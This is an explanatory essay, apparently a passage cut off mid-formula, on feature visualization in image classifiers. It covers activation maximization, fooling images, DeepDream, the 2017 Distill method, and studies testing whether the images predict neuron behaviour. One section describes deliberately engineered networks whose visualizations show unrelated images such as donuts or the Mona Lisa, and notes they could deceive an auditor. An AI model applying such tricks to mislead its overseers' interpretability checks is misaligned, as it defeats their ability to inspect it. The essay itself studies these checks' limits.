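# The original case for feature visualization, from activation maximization to the Circuits thread

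## Activation maximization before 2017

Feature visualization is a method for studying artificial neural networks by generating images. A researcher picks one part of an image-recognition network, and a program gradually alters an image until that part responds strongly. The researcher then takes the finished image as evidence of what the part detects. The core of the method dates from a 2009 technical report from the Université de Montréal, and its best-known form appeared in a 2017 article in the online journal Distill. From 2020, researchers used it in the Circuits thread, a series of Distill articles in which they tried to explain one network neuron by neuron. Before 2017, researchers had already developed the basic procedure and found a serious reason to distrust it.

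### What a neuron is, and why anyone asks what it detects

An image classifier turns the pixel values of a picture into a score for each category on a fixed list. It does this through a series of layers, each made up of neurons, or units. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. Many networks then replace a negative total with zero, including the example network in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening essay of the Circuits thread. The resulting number is the neuron's activation.

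During training, an algorithm runs labeled photographs through the network, compares the final scores with the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The labels specify only what the final scores should be. Nobody decides what a neuron in a middle layer should respond to, so researchers have to find that out after training.

The 2017 article and the Circuits thread mainly study GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the network, which has 22 layers with weights, an input of 224 by 224 color pixels, and 1,000 output categories. The network is convolutional, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image and produces a grid of activations. The layer called mixed4e in the Circuits thread has 832 neurons, each with a 14-by-14 grid. The thread treats the whole grid (one "channel")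 as one neuron, and 4e:55 is unit 55 of that layer. An ensemble of seven such networks won the 2014 ImageNet challenge. For 6.67% of the test images, the right label was not among its five best guesses.

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by the nouns of WordNet, a database of English word meanings. It contained 14,197,122 images as of August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The classification challenge uses a subset with 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images and one category label per image. The label on a photograph of a dog may name its breed, but not its ears, its fur or the lawn behind it.

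The last piece of vocabulary is the gradient. For a given neuron and a given image, the gradient is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry tells how fast the activation would rise if that value went up slightly. Training uses gradients too, but there they concern the weights. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, explain that activation maximization freezes the weights and changes the image:

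new image = old image + (step size × gradient of the activation)

Repeat this a few hundred times and the activation climbs.

The survey traces the motive to neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. Neuroscientists call images that make a cell fire its preferred stimuli. Engineers also have practical reasons. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) point out that AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier, has 60 million parameters, and that an earlier technique for visualizing hidden neurons had already led to a design change that produced the best ImageNet results of 2013. In a near copy of AlexNet, they also found a neuron that responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, although "face" is not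 an ImageNet category.

One way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. But a photograph contains many things. According to the survey, if the top image shows a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the neuron responds to the bird or the branch.

### The 2009 method

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, started from much the same complaint. With real images they had to choose how many top examples to keep, and then guess what the examples had in common. They decided that the restriction to real images was needless and posed an optimization problem instead:

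x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is an image, written as a list of pixel values, and h(x) is the activation of the chosen unit (Erhan and colleagues used the weighted sum plus a constant, before applying any further function). The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The image x* gives the highest activation among all images whose norm equals a fixed number, ρ. Without this constraint, the problem may have no maximum. For example, if a unit only adds up weighted pixels, doubling every pixel value doubles the sum, so a positive sum can grow without limit.

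A first-layer unit's activation is a linear function of the pixels, so the image of a given norm that maximizes it is proportional to the unit's weights. Researchers had long displayed first-layer weights as small pictures, usually of edges or pen strokes, so activation maximization agreed with the older method where that method worked. In deeper layers, the best image cannot be read from the unit's weights because the activation is a complicated function of the pixels. This function may have many separate peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at any of them.

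Erhan and colleagues started with an image of random pixel values between 0 and 1 and repeatedly took steps along the gradient of the activation. After every step, they rescaled the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset. They stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. They did not force the pixels to stay between 0 and 1; when they tried that on digits, the results got worse.

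They ran the procedure on deep belief nets, in which each layer learns a probability model of the output of the layer below, and on stacked denoising autoencoders, in which each layer learns to restore its input after random corruption. Both were much smaller than GoogLeNet. The data were 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, an enlarged version of the standard MNIST collection, and 100,000 patches of natural photographs, each 12 by 12 pixels. The digit results they show come from networks trained without labels, though they report similar observations after training with labels.

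To test whether the starting point affected the result, they tried nine random starts per unit. Most led to roughly the same pattern, with similar final activations. This surprised them, and they wrote that either they were "consistently lucky" or the units' activation functions had close to a single peak, at least for these data. The consistency mattered because one picture can represent a unit only if the search produces roughly the same picture each time. They also fed each unit's optimal pattern to the other units and found that the patterns were mostly specific to their own units. In the third layer, some of the digit patterns looked like pseudo-digits, and some of the photograph patterns showed corners.

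Erhan and colleagues compared the results with a second technique, in which they fixed one unit of the deep belief net at 1 and generated images from the network. Those samples looked like plausible digits or patches, while the optimized images looked more like parts of images. They thought the optimized images might give the more accurate picture of a single unit, since a generated sample also reflects all the other units. However, a person has to judge which real inputs would fit the part shown in an optimized image.

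The authors themselves reported the main limit, which was that the optimization no longer converged to a single optimum when they moved from 12-by-12 to 20-by-20 patches. They attributed this to the complexity of the images. Their data support that explanation over image size alone, because the digit images had not caused this problem even though they have 784 pixels and a 20-by-20 patch has only 400. They doubted that one simple picture could still represent each unit when the images were large, but thought that convolutional networks might make this possible.

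This one problem turned out to be less serious than they feared. Nguyen and colleagues write in their 2019 survey that different random starts often converge to similar results. However, if nine searches reach the same result, that shows that the result is easy to reach from noise. The neuron may still respond to other kinds of input that the search never finds, a problem that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune took up in 2016.

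### Images that fool the classifier

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, posted in 2014 and published in 2015, raised the larger problem. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune looked for images that a classifier would assign to a category with high confidence. They had hoped the images would be recognizable, but most were not.

Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. It keeps the best image found so far for each category, mutates one of these images at random, and replaces the best image in any category where the mutant scores higher. They encoded images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel is a separate number that mutates independently, which tends to produce something like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's color from its coordinates, which favors symmetry and repetition. The indirect encoding can produce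 recognizable pictures, since people who bred images by hand on a public website had already made some with it.

On MNIST digits, both encodings produced unrecognizable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder, and there the encodings came apart:

| Encoding, tested on AlexNet | Generations | Median confidence over the 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (separate pixels) | 20,000 | 21.59% |
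| Indirect (regular patterns) | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Even with the direct encoding, the network's confidence reached 99% for 45 categories. The median confidence for the indirect encoding was similar to the network's confidence on natural images.

Nguyen and colleagues then did the same with gradient ascent, a method close to Erhan's. They repeated an earlier experiment by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman with small changes and obtained mostly unrecognizable images at 99.99% confidence. Adding regularization, a penalty or other technique that steers the search away from such images, made the images more recognizable and lowered the confidence slightly.

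Activation maximization relies on inferring that if an image activates a neuron strongly, it shows what the neuron detects. Fooling images produce about as strong an activation as an image can, but a person who looks at them learns little or nothing about the photographs that the network classifies correctly. High activation alone is therefore not enough to justify the inference. Even when an image is recognizable, if the experimenter had to add constraints to get it, some of what people recognize may come from the constraints.

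The experiments behind this finding tested category outputs, not neurons in the middle of the network, and the confidence they measured is relative to the other categories. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) notes that the easiest way to raise a category's probability is often to make the alternatives less likely. But it reports the same problem for hidden neurons, where optimization without constraints produces noise and high-frequency patterns, so these caveats weaken the finding only slightly.

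The fooling images shared some features with the classes they were assigned to. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues explained this by what classifiers learn. A classifier can separate categories using a few distinctive features, without modeling what a whole photograph looks like. The region of possible images that it labels "starfish" may therefore be far larger than the region that real starfish photographs occupy, and an optimizer can find images in it that are far from any real photograph. Some of the images also transferred between networks. AlexNet gave 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet the same top label as GoogLeNet did.

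All three authors soon argued, in a 2015 paper with two colleagues (Yosinski et al.), that the case was less hopeless than it looked. They described unconstrained images as collections of "hacks", such as extreme pixel values and repeated motifs, and suggested that earlier constraints had been too weak. With somewhat better constraints (the next section explains how such regularizers work), they produced images of beetles with structure spanning more than 100 pixels. They concluded that a classifier's weights hold not only distinctive details, such as a jaguar's spots, but also, to some extent, its four legs. This seems right, since their constraints were so simple that the beetles' structure can hardly have come from them, but the result doesn't establish how far to trust the details of any particular picture.

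### Inceptionism and DeepDream

In June 2015, the Google engineers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka brought the technique to a wide audience with *Inceptionism*. They started from random noise and adjusted the image toward a category such as "banana". They wrote that this did not work very well by itself. It did work once they required the image to have statistics similar to those of natural images, such as correlations between neighboring pixels. Neighboring pixels usually resemble each other in photographs but not in random noise, so the requirement rules out much of the noise whatever the category.

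They proposed using the pictures to check whether a network had learned the right thing. For example, a fork needs a handle and a few tines, but its color should not matter. In their example of a failure, the images they optimized for the dumbbell category showed dumbbells with a muscular arm attached. They guessed that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

The word "perhaps" is warranted, because the post includes no count of arms in the training photographs and no test on dumbbells lying alone on the floor. The pictures suggest only that adding an arm probably raised the dumbbell score, or at least did not lower it. They don't show whether the network would miss a dumbbell without an arm, which a few dozen photographs could have settled. Still, the example is an excellent illustration of how visualization can raise a suspicion worth testing, since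 someone who looked only at accuracy figures would have had no reason to think about arms.

The same post introduced a second procedure, which became famous. Mordvintsev and colleagues fed the network an ordinary photograph, picked a layer, and changed the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer already responded to. Low layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, while high layers produced whole objects. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each round made it look more like one, which increased the network's response to birds, until a detailed bird appeared. Two weeks later, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) released the code in *DeepDream*, letting users supply their own images and choose the layers to enhance.

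The feedback comes from the DeepDream objective, which *Feature Visualization* gives as the layer's squared activations over all neurons and positions. The gradient of a squared activation a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so each neuron influences the image update in proportion to its current activation. Other things equal, a neuron at 10 has ten times the influence of one at 1, and a neuron at zero has none. Small initial differences in activation therefore grow as the image is updated.

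A DeepDream picture and a visualization of one neuron are evidence for different things, although they can look alike and both come from gradient ascent on pixels. To visualize a single neuron, such as 4e:55, the researcher chooses it beforehand and usually starts from noise, so whatever appears in the image is there because it raised that neuron's activation or because the constraints favored it. DeepDream has no such target. Hundreds of neurons contribute, the starting photograph determines which of them dominate, and nobody can tell from the picture which neuron is responsible for a bird that appears in it. The training data also affect the picture. The engineers' network had learned mostly from images of animals, and it filled the clouds with animals. In Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah and Satyanarayan make the same distinction between what individual neurons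 do and what is merely "interesting to the network".

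## How the 2017 method makes an image

Before a program can optimize an image, someone has to choose which number the program should raise. For DeepDream, that number was a whole layer's squared activations. *Feature Visualization* lists four narrower objectives: a neuron's activation at a single position, its activation over the whole grid (the channel), the score of an output category, and the probability of that category. The developers used the channel objective for most of their images. It rewards a pattern wherever it appears, so the finished image often contains many copies of that pattern.

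A classifier turns its scores into probabilities in one step, the softmax. It raises e to the power of each score and divides the result by the total over all categories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If a classifier had only two categories and gave an image a score of 5 for "banana" and 3 for "lemon", the probability of "banana" would be 88%. If an optimizer then lowered the lemon score to 1, the probability of "banana" would rise to 98%, even though the image would have gained no evidence of a banana.

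The developers preferred the scores because the images looked better. The lemon example gives the usual explanation for this, but they mention another possibility, that the softmax is hard to optimize through. They tried a standard remedy for that difficulty and it didn't help, which is some evidence against the second explanation. A drawback of using scores is that those of other categories can rise along with the target's.

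### Where the noise comes from

Unconstrained optimization produces high-frequency noise, and tuning the step size did not remove it. After a long run, the image usually also showed some of what the neuron detects, but the noise dominated.

The developers did not fully understand the cause, but they thought that strided convolutions and pooling played an important part. A strided convolution skips positions as its filter moves across the image. For example, a filter that is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3 of a row, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall under two placements of the filter, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall under one. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the contributions from every placement that covers it, so the gradient tends to be larger at every second pixel, which makes a checkerboard in two dimensions.

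Pooling also shrinks the grid, often by keeping only the largest value in each small block, in which case only that value's position receives any gradient. GoogLeNet halves the grid four times between its 224-by-224 input and the 14-by-14 grids of mixed4e. This explains fairly well how fine patterns get into the image, but less well why neurons respond to them so strongly. The developers linked that strong response to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them.

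### From no regularization to real photographs

*Feature Visualization* places the known remedies on a spectrum that runs from optimization without any regularizer to a search through a dataset, which can return only real images. Three families of regularizers lie in between. Results closer to the dataset end look more realistic, but they are more likely to include things that merely accompany what the neuron detects.

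Frequency penalties reduce the noise directly. One version subtracts a penalty for differences between neighboring pixels, and another blurs the image slightly after every step. Blurring weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones, so it acts as a penalty that grows with frequency. Edges are also high-frequency patterns, so these penalties weaken them along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which blurs while preserving edges, reduces this problem a little.

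Random transformations shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each gradient computation, so the image has to activate the neuron in many versions. A checkerboard that depends on exact pixel positions can stop activating the neuron when the image moves by one pixel, while an eye or a wheel still activates it. The transformations also weaken the activation. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, using a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a set of patches. The target category's score was 3.22 with the 2017 method's transformations and 12.4 without them, but the images made without them were less like photographs of the category.

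Learned priors are the strongest of the three. They use a second model, trained on real images, to keep the result realistic. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) is a current example. A language model fills in the blanks of a sentence, an image generator makes an image from the sentence, and the classifier under study scores the image. The gradient then runs back through the whole chain and changes the choice of words.

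Such images can look like photographs, but it is hard to tell whether a detail came from the classifier or the generator. If the picture for some category shows a beach, the classifier may respond to sand, or the generator may just tend to draw beaches for the chosen word. *Feature Visualization* points out this problem, which seems to be the most serious drawback of any of the three families, because the generator adds the kind of detail that people find convincing.

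Simpler regularizers have a milder form of the same problem. With a penalty R(x) of strength λ, the program looks for the image that maximizes

s(x) − λR(x)

where s(x) is the activation. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x)) × exp(−λR(x)). The second factor works as a crude theory of what images look like, and every finished picture mixes it with the neuron's response. A penalty on neighboring differences, for example, makes pictures too smooth. The advantage over a learned prior is that a reader can know in advance what a simple penalty favors, and smoothness cannot add a beach.

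### Searching in other coordinates

The 2017 article's main technical contribution was preconditioning. The program adjusts the coefficients of a Fourier transform instead of pixels. The transform describes an image as a sum of waves, and a wave's frequency is the number of cycles that fit across the image. In photographs, low frequencies are much stronger than high ones, so the method scales the coefficients to give all frequencies equal energy.

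Suppose, for example, that the program adjusts a number z, and a wave of frequency f appears in the image with strength c = z/f. If the gradient with respect to c is g, the gradient with respect to z is g/f. A step of size η therefore changes z by ηg/f and c by ηg/f². If g is the same for both frequencies, plain gradient ascent changes the strength of the frequency 8 wave by 1/64 as much as that of the frequency 1 wave.

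The developers used Adam, a variant of gradient ascent that divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of its gradient. When the gradients are steady, every z moves by about the same amount, so c moves in proportion to 1/f and the ratio is closer to 1/8.

The red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together, and the Fourier transform does not remove this correlation. So the developers measured it in the training images and switched to color coordinates that are uncorrelated.

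None of this changes which image has the highest activation. But if the activation has many separate peaks, other coordinates can change which peak the search reaches. The published settings combine preconditioning with random transformations. At each of 2,560 steps, with Adam's learning rate at 0.05, the program does the following:

1. It pads the image by 16 pixels.
2. It shifts the image by up to 16 pixels.
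3. It scales the image by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. It rotates the image by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. It shifts the image again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. It crops the padding and computes the gradient.

A rotation of 5 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the center by almost 9 pixels, which is enough to disrupt a checkerboard but not to turn a horizontal edge into a diagonal one.

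The developers doubted whether preconditioning was a regularizer. The images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that ordinary gradient ascent is only slower and might eventually reach the same result. But preconditioning reduced high-frequency patterns even when they switched off every other regularizer. Both observations make sense if the program stops long before it converges, because high frequencies then have too little time to grow. Preconditioning would then act as a regularizer even if it only changes how fast different frequencies grow.

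Later evidence supports this reading. Fel and colleagues used the 2017 coordinates to make images for all 1,000 ImageNet categories of a vision transformer, and the images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. They didn't see this excess in older networks such as VGG. Preconditioning slows high frequencies down but doesn't exclude them. Their own method, MACO, limits them by fixing the strength of every wave at the ImageNet average and letting the program change only the waves' positions.

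### Do the images stand for behavior on photographs?

In the blog post announcing *Feature Visualization*, the developers wrote that they could visualize what every neuron in GoogLeNet detects. If so, people should be able to use an optimized image to learn how the neuron responds to real ones. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) challenged this with altered networks, measurements on an ordinary network, and a proof.

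They began by building networks that mislead anyone who relies on the pictures. Suppose neuron F responds to feathers and neuron D to donuts. They trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images from any stage of an optimization run. With a large constant k, they then wired up a new neuron A:

B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F + kE − k)
A = B + C

For a photograph, B is zero and A equals F, so A responds to feathers. During optimization, C is zero and A equals D, so the visualization of A shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer of GoogLeNet, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.15% to 68.74%. By replacing D with a fixed filter, they could also make a neuron's visualization show the *Mona Lisa*.

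A variant for another network, ResNet-50, needed no classifier. It added a term to each neuron that stays at zero for natural images and becomes nonzero only at very high activations. All 512 neurons of one layer then produced nearly the same picture, and accuracy did not change. The trick works because optimized images usually activate a neuron far more than photographs do. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), a study of a model that predicts brain responses, the predicted response of a face-selective area was about four times as large for an optimized image as for a portrait photograph.

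Someone had to build these circuits on purpose, so they aren't evidence that ordinary training produces anything like them. They matter for audits because a company could use them to deceive a regulator who relied on visualizations. They also show that a neuron's visualization can be completely unrelated to its behavior on photographs.

To find out whether something similar happens in an unaltered network, Geirhos and colleagues tested GoogLeNet. They picked ten ImageNet categories at random and made ten visualizations for each category's output neuron. Then they used rank correlation to compare every layer's activations for these images with its activations for real photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories.

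The visualizations scored near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. By this measure, a visualization of an airplane was about as similar to photographs of airplanes as a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third. The fact that visualizations are unusual images does not seem to explain the low scores by itself. In a dataset of photographs from outside the ImageNet categories, images of the same class were still much more similar to each other than visualizations were to photographs, except in the last few layers.

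This is the most important of their results, because nobody tampered with the network. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, which goes further than their measurements. A correlation over a whole layer counts every neuron, including those that respond to lawns and skies. If optimization leaves out the background, as its developers hoped, the similarity should drop somewhat even when the picture correctly shows what the neuron responds to. Low similarity in the early layers is also weak evidence, since two photographs of dogs may share few edges. But the middle layers contain neurons for textures and parts of objects, and a good picture of a dog should score clearly above zero there. The test also covered only output neurons, while the claims in the 2017 article and the Circuits thread are mostly about hidden ones.

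Geirhos and colleagues proved a limit on what anyone could infer from a perfect visualization. Let f(x) be a neuron's activation, between 0 and 1, for an image x. Someone learns which images give the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, and then has to predict f(x) for a new image. Guessing the midpoint of the two activations is never off by more than half the difference between them. The proof shows that no other rule guarantees a smaller maximum error, even for someone who knows that f is a trained neural network or that it never decreases as pixel values rise.

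An image with a single pixel shows why. One function could stay at 0 until the pixel reaches 0.5 and then climb to 1, while another climbs from 0 to 1 by the time the pixel reaches 0.5 and then stays there. Both have a minimum when the pixel is 0 and a maximum when it is 1, but at 0.5 the first function is 0 and the second is 1. The visualization is the same for both, so we can't use it to tell whether a function's value on a new image is closer to its maximum or its minimum. Stronger assumptions, such as a tight known limit on how fast f can change, can make that prediction possible.

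The theorem describes the worst case. For any neuron, some other function with the same visualization would make the prediction wrong, but training may rarely produce that function. The large error also only has to occur for some possible array of pixels, and most such arrays look like static. Geirhos and colleagues left open how often trained networks resemble their counterexamples, and noted that people in earlier experiments had predicted activations better than chance, which the theorem allows. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee for arbitrary networks, but experiments still have to determine whether the pictures are informative about a particular network.

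### Methods since 2023

Fel and colleagues ran one such experiment with 174 people. Participants saw visualizations of an output neuron, then two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and picked the copy they thought activated the neuron more. Across three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer), people who saw MACO images did better than people who saw images from the 2017 method. The scores of people who saw the 2017 images did not differ significantly from those of people who saw no visualizations. This is a poor result for the 2017 method, though the experiment did not test GoogLeNet.

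Other classifiers can still recognize some of these images. When Fel and colleagues showed 2017-style images to six other classifiers, the classifiers gave the intended label in 20% to 64% of cases. Random guessing among the 1,000 categories would be right 0.1% of the time.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, gave up maximization altogether. Their program adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images. For a hidden neuron, the references are image patches that activate it strongly, and the program gives more weight to activations that contribute to the neuron's response. Görgün and colleagues then checked how often category images received the right label, both from the network that they were made for and from CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text:

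| Images | ResNet50's own label | CLIP's label (ResNet50 images) | ViT-L-16's own label | CLIP's label (ViT-L-16 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 21.30% | 6.73% | 25.30% | 1.67% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% | 44.33% | 3.93% |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% | 99.80% | 68.17% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.11% | – | 64.78% |

ResNet50 classified only about a fifth of the 2017-style images as the category whose score they were meant to maximize. Görgün and colleagues attributed this to irrelevant features in the images, which one would expect from an objective that lets other scores rise too. In their study with 58 people, VITAL's images also received better ratings.

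VITAL has an advantage in these tests because it starts from real images of the category. Its success shows that networks and people recognize its pictures, but it is weaker evidence that the pictures reveal anything not already in the reference images. In one part of the study, participants rated how well a hidden neuron's visualization matched the images that most strongly activate that neuron, and VITAL had used such images as its target.

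Zhou and colleagues objected to maximization for a different reason. The most probable outcome can be very unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60. They therefore draw samples from a distribution proportional to p(x) × exp(βs(x)), where an image generator supplies p(x), the probability of x as a natural image, and β sets how strongly the activation s(x) counts. They tested this on 100 features that an auxiliary network had extracted from DINOv3, a recent vision model. Four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made it. On a scale from 1 to 4, the samples averaged 2.92 and MACO's images 1.92, at similar activations.

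These ratings did not test whether people could predict the model's responses, so a concept that seemed clear could still be wrong. Better evidence that optimized images capture something real comes from brain research. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) used an image network to predict brain activity and optimized images to raise the predicted activity in chosen regions. When people in a scanner were shown some of these images, the targeted regions reliably responded. The images therefore had effects outside the network that produced them, but they may not be typical of what those regions normally respond to.

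Newer methods have moved toward the dataset end of the 2017 spectrum, and they have the drawback that the article described. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can miss evidence that matters to the model but does not look natural. If a neuron responds to a texture that rarely appears in photographs, their method will tend to omit it, while the noisier 2017 method might show it.

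## Optimized images compared with dataset examples

Searching a dataset needs no regularizer and returns photographs, which anyone can read. *Feature Visualization* still argues for optimizing images, mainly because optimization separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany those causes. The paper also mentions flexibility, since a researcher can ask how an image would have to change for a second neuron to respond as well, or follow one neuron through training.

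If a neuron responds to dogs' eyes, the dataset photographs that activate it most will show whole faces, so they leave it unclear which part of the face the neuron responds to. Gradient ascent from noise should produce an image with eyes but no ears, because ears would not raise the activation.

### What the causal argument supports

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues write that an optimized image establishes a causal link because everything in it "was added to cause the neuron to fire more". This is right up to a point, since each gradient step works as a small experiment on the network, while collecting photographs involves no experiment.

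"Everything" is too strong, though, because the regularizer and the random starting image also affect the result. Even a perfect version of the argument would show only that the pattern in the image can raise the activation. Optimizing an image for a neuron that responds to both eyes and wheels may still produce a picture of eyes alone. The argument also concerns a very unusual image, and Geirhos and colleagues built networks in which photographs activate a neuron for a completely different reason than the optimized image does.

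The developers of feature visualization knew that a neuron might also respond to inputs unlike its optimized image, and they relied on dataset examples to find such inputs. Photographs can reveal a second kind of input that the optimizer missed, and a researcher can look at moderate activations as well as the highest ones. But even after gathering seven kinds of evidence about curve detectors, their best-studied neurons, Olah and colleagues did not rule out a rare second stimulus.

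Researchers can also run experiments without optimization. If they suspect that the ears are irrelevant, they can cover the ears in a photograph and measure the activation again. This tests whether the ears affect the activation in a nearly natural image, but someone has to think of the ears first. Optimization seems most useful when nobody yet has a hypothesis to test.

### Experiments with people

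If optimized images isolate causes, people who study them should be able to predict a neuron's behavior. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1 with images from the 2017 method. Participants saw some reference images that activated a neuron very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. Alongside these were two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's activation range, and participants had to pick the one that activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

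The ten participants in the first experiment were right in 82 ± 4% of trials with optimized images as references and 92 ± 2% with photographs (the margins are two standard errors). Without references, they did little better than chance. The optimized images clearly helped, but participants made about twice as many errors with them as with photographs and took about 3.7 seconds longer to answer correctly.

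In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap widened to 72% against 91%. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, the scores were 64% and 73%. Scores did not differ significantly with participants' experience of such networks, or between neurons picked for their clear visualizations and neurons picked at random. The second of these results is some evidence that published examples are not wildly unrepresentative.

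One might object that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answered that explanations are mainly supposed to cover natural inputs. That is a good answer if the goal is prediction, but their task hardly requires participants to tell causes from correlates. If a neuron responds to snouts and its top photographs show dogs, a participant who thinks it detects dogs will pick the photograph with the dog and usually be right.

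Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), much the same group, then tested whether people understood what caused a neuron to activate, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They asked people which of two partly covered copies of a strongly activating photograph activated the neuron more, much the same task that Fel and colleagues later used. The cover was a square of 90 by 90 pixels, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Because both copies came from the same photograph, people could no longer answer just by recognizing a dog.

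They recruited 323 people online and gave each of them one kind of reference:

- nine optimized images, made to differ from each other
- nine photographs
- five photographs and four optimized images
- nine photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch
- no references

People with optimized images were right in 67 ± 4% of trials, and people with no references in 60 ± 3%. The other kinds of reference all gave 66% or 67%. The two lead authors also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. Always picking the copy that hides less of the main object would have scored about 63%.

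This result counts against the 2017 argument because the experiment tested the advantage that the argument claims. Optimized images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. The developers used both kinds of image together, so the mixed condition is the most relevant to their practice, and it did no better than either kind alone.

The experiment could have missed a small difference, because its margins of error were 3 to 5 points. The square also covers about a sixth of a 224-by-224 image, so it will often hide a dog's eyes and snout together. When it does, a picture that correctly singles out the eyes doesn't help the viewer. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that the square's fixed size and shape limit how precisely the test can target a cause. For many neurons, performance was close to chance regardless of which reference images participants saw, and it tended to improve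 when the two copies differed more in activation.

Photographs had a ten-point lead over optimized images in the first study and none in the second. Perhaps much of that lead came from correlates, which help people choose between two different photographs but not between two copies of the same photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier task online and photographs won again, so the online setting does not explain the change. Both studies measured what people can predict about strongly activating photographs within a few seconds. A picture could be correct and still hard to use, and neither study tested what a researcher could learn by combining the pictures with the network's weights.

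### One neuron, several facets

Even when interpreted correctly, an optimized image shows only one local peak in a neuron's activation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, illustrated this with the output neuron for "grocery store" in CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The neuron has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a storefront seen from the parking lot. Ordinary activation maximization does not specify which of these facets to draw, so different areas of the image may develop into fragments of different facets.

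Their solution was to change the starting image:

1. Collect the roughly 1,300 training photographs labeled "grocery store".
2. Run each through the network and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer.
3. Compress each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most.
4. Place the photographs on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that puts similar items close together.
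5. Divide the map into ten clusters.
6. In each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the center, pixel by pixel.
7. Run activation maximization from each average.

The pictures for the grocery store neuron included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the front of a shop. The network's top label was "custard apple" for one picture and "fig" for another, with "grocery store" second for both. These labels are understandable because many of the training photographs for the category show little except fruit. For hidden neurons, Nguyen and colleagues started from the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated each neuron most strongly. They found several facets in neurons at every level, and more facets in higher layers.

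The method weakens part of the causal argument because the optimizer did not add everything in the finished picture. An average of 15 photographs already has the colors and rough layout of a produce aisle. The researcher also sets the number of clusters, so a setting of ten produces ten facets whether the neuron has two or thirty. Facets that are missing from the dataset cannot appear. Still, the pictures showed that a single image of a neuron can leave out most of what activates it, and running the optimizer longer from the same starting point would not have fixed that.

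### The diversity term

"Feature Visualization" (2017) describes a way to get variety without a dataset. The method optimizes several images at once and adds a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. This term borrows from style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another.

For each image, the program computes a Gram matrix G. The entry for neurons i and j of a layer is

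Gᵢⱼ = sum over all positions of (activation of i × activation of j)

The entry is large when both neurons are active at the same places. The program writes each matrix as one long list of numbers, vec(G), and computes

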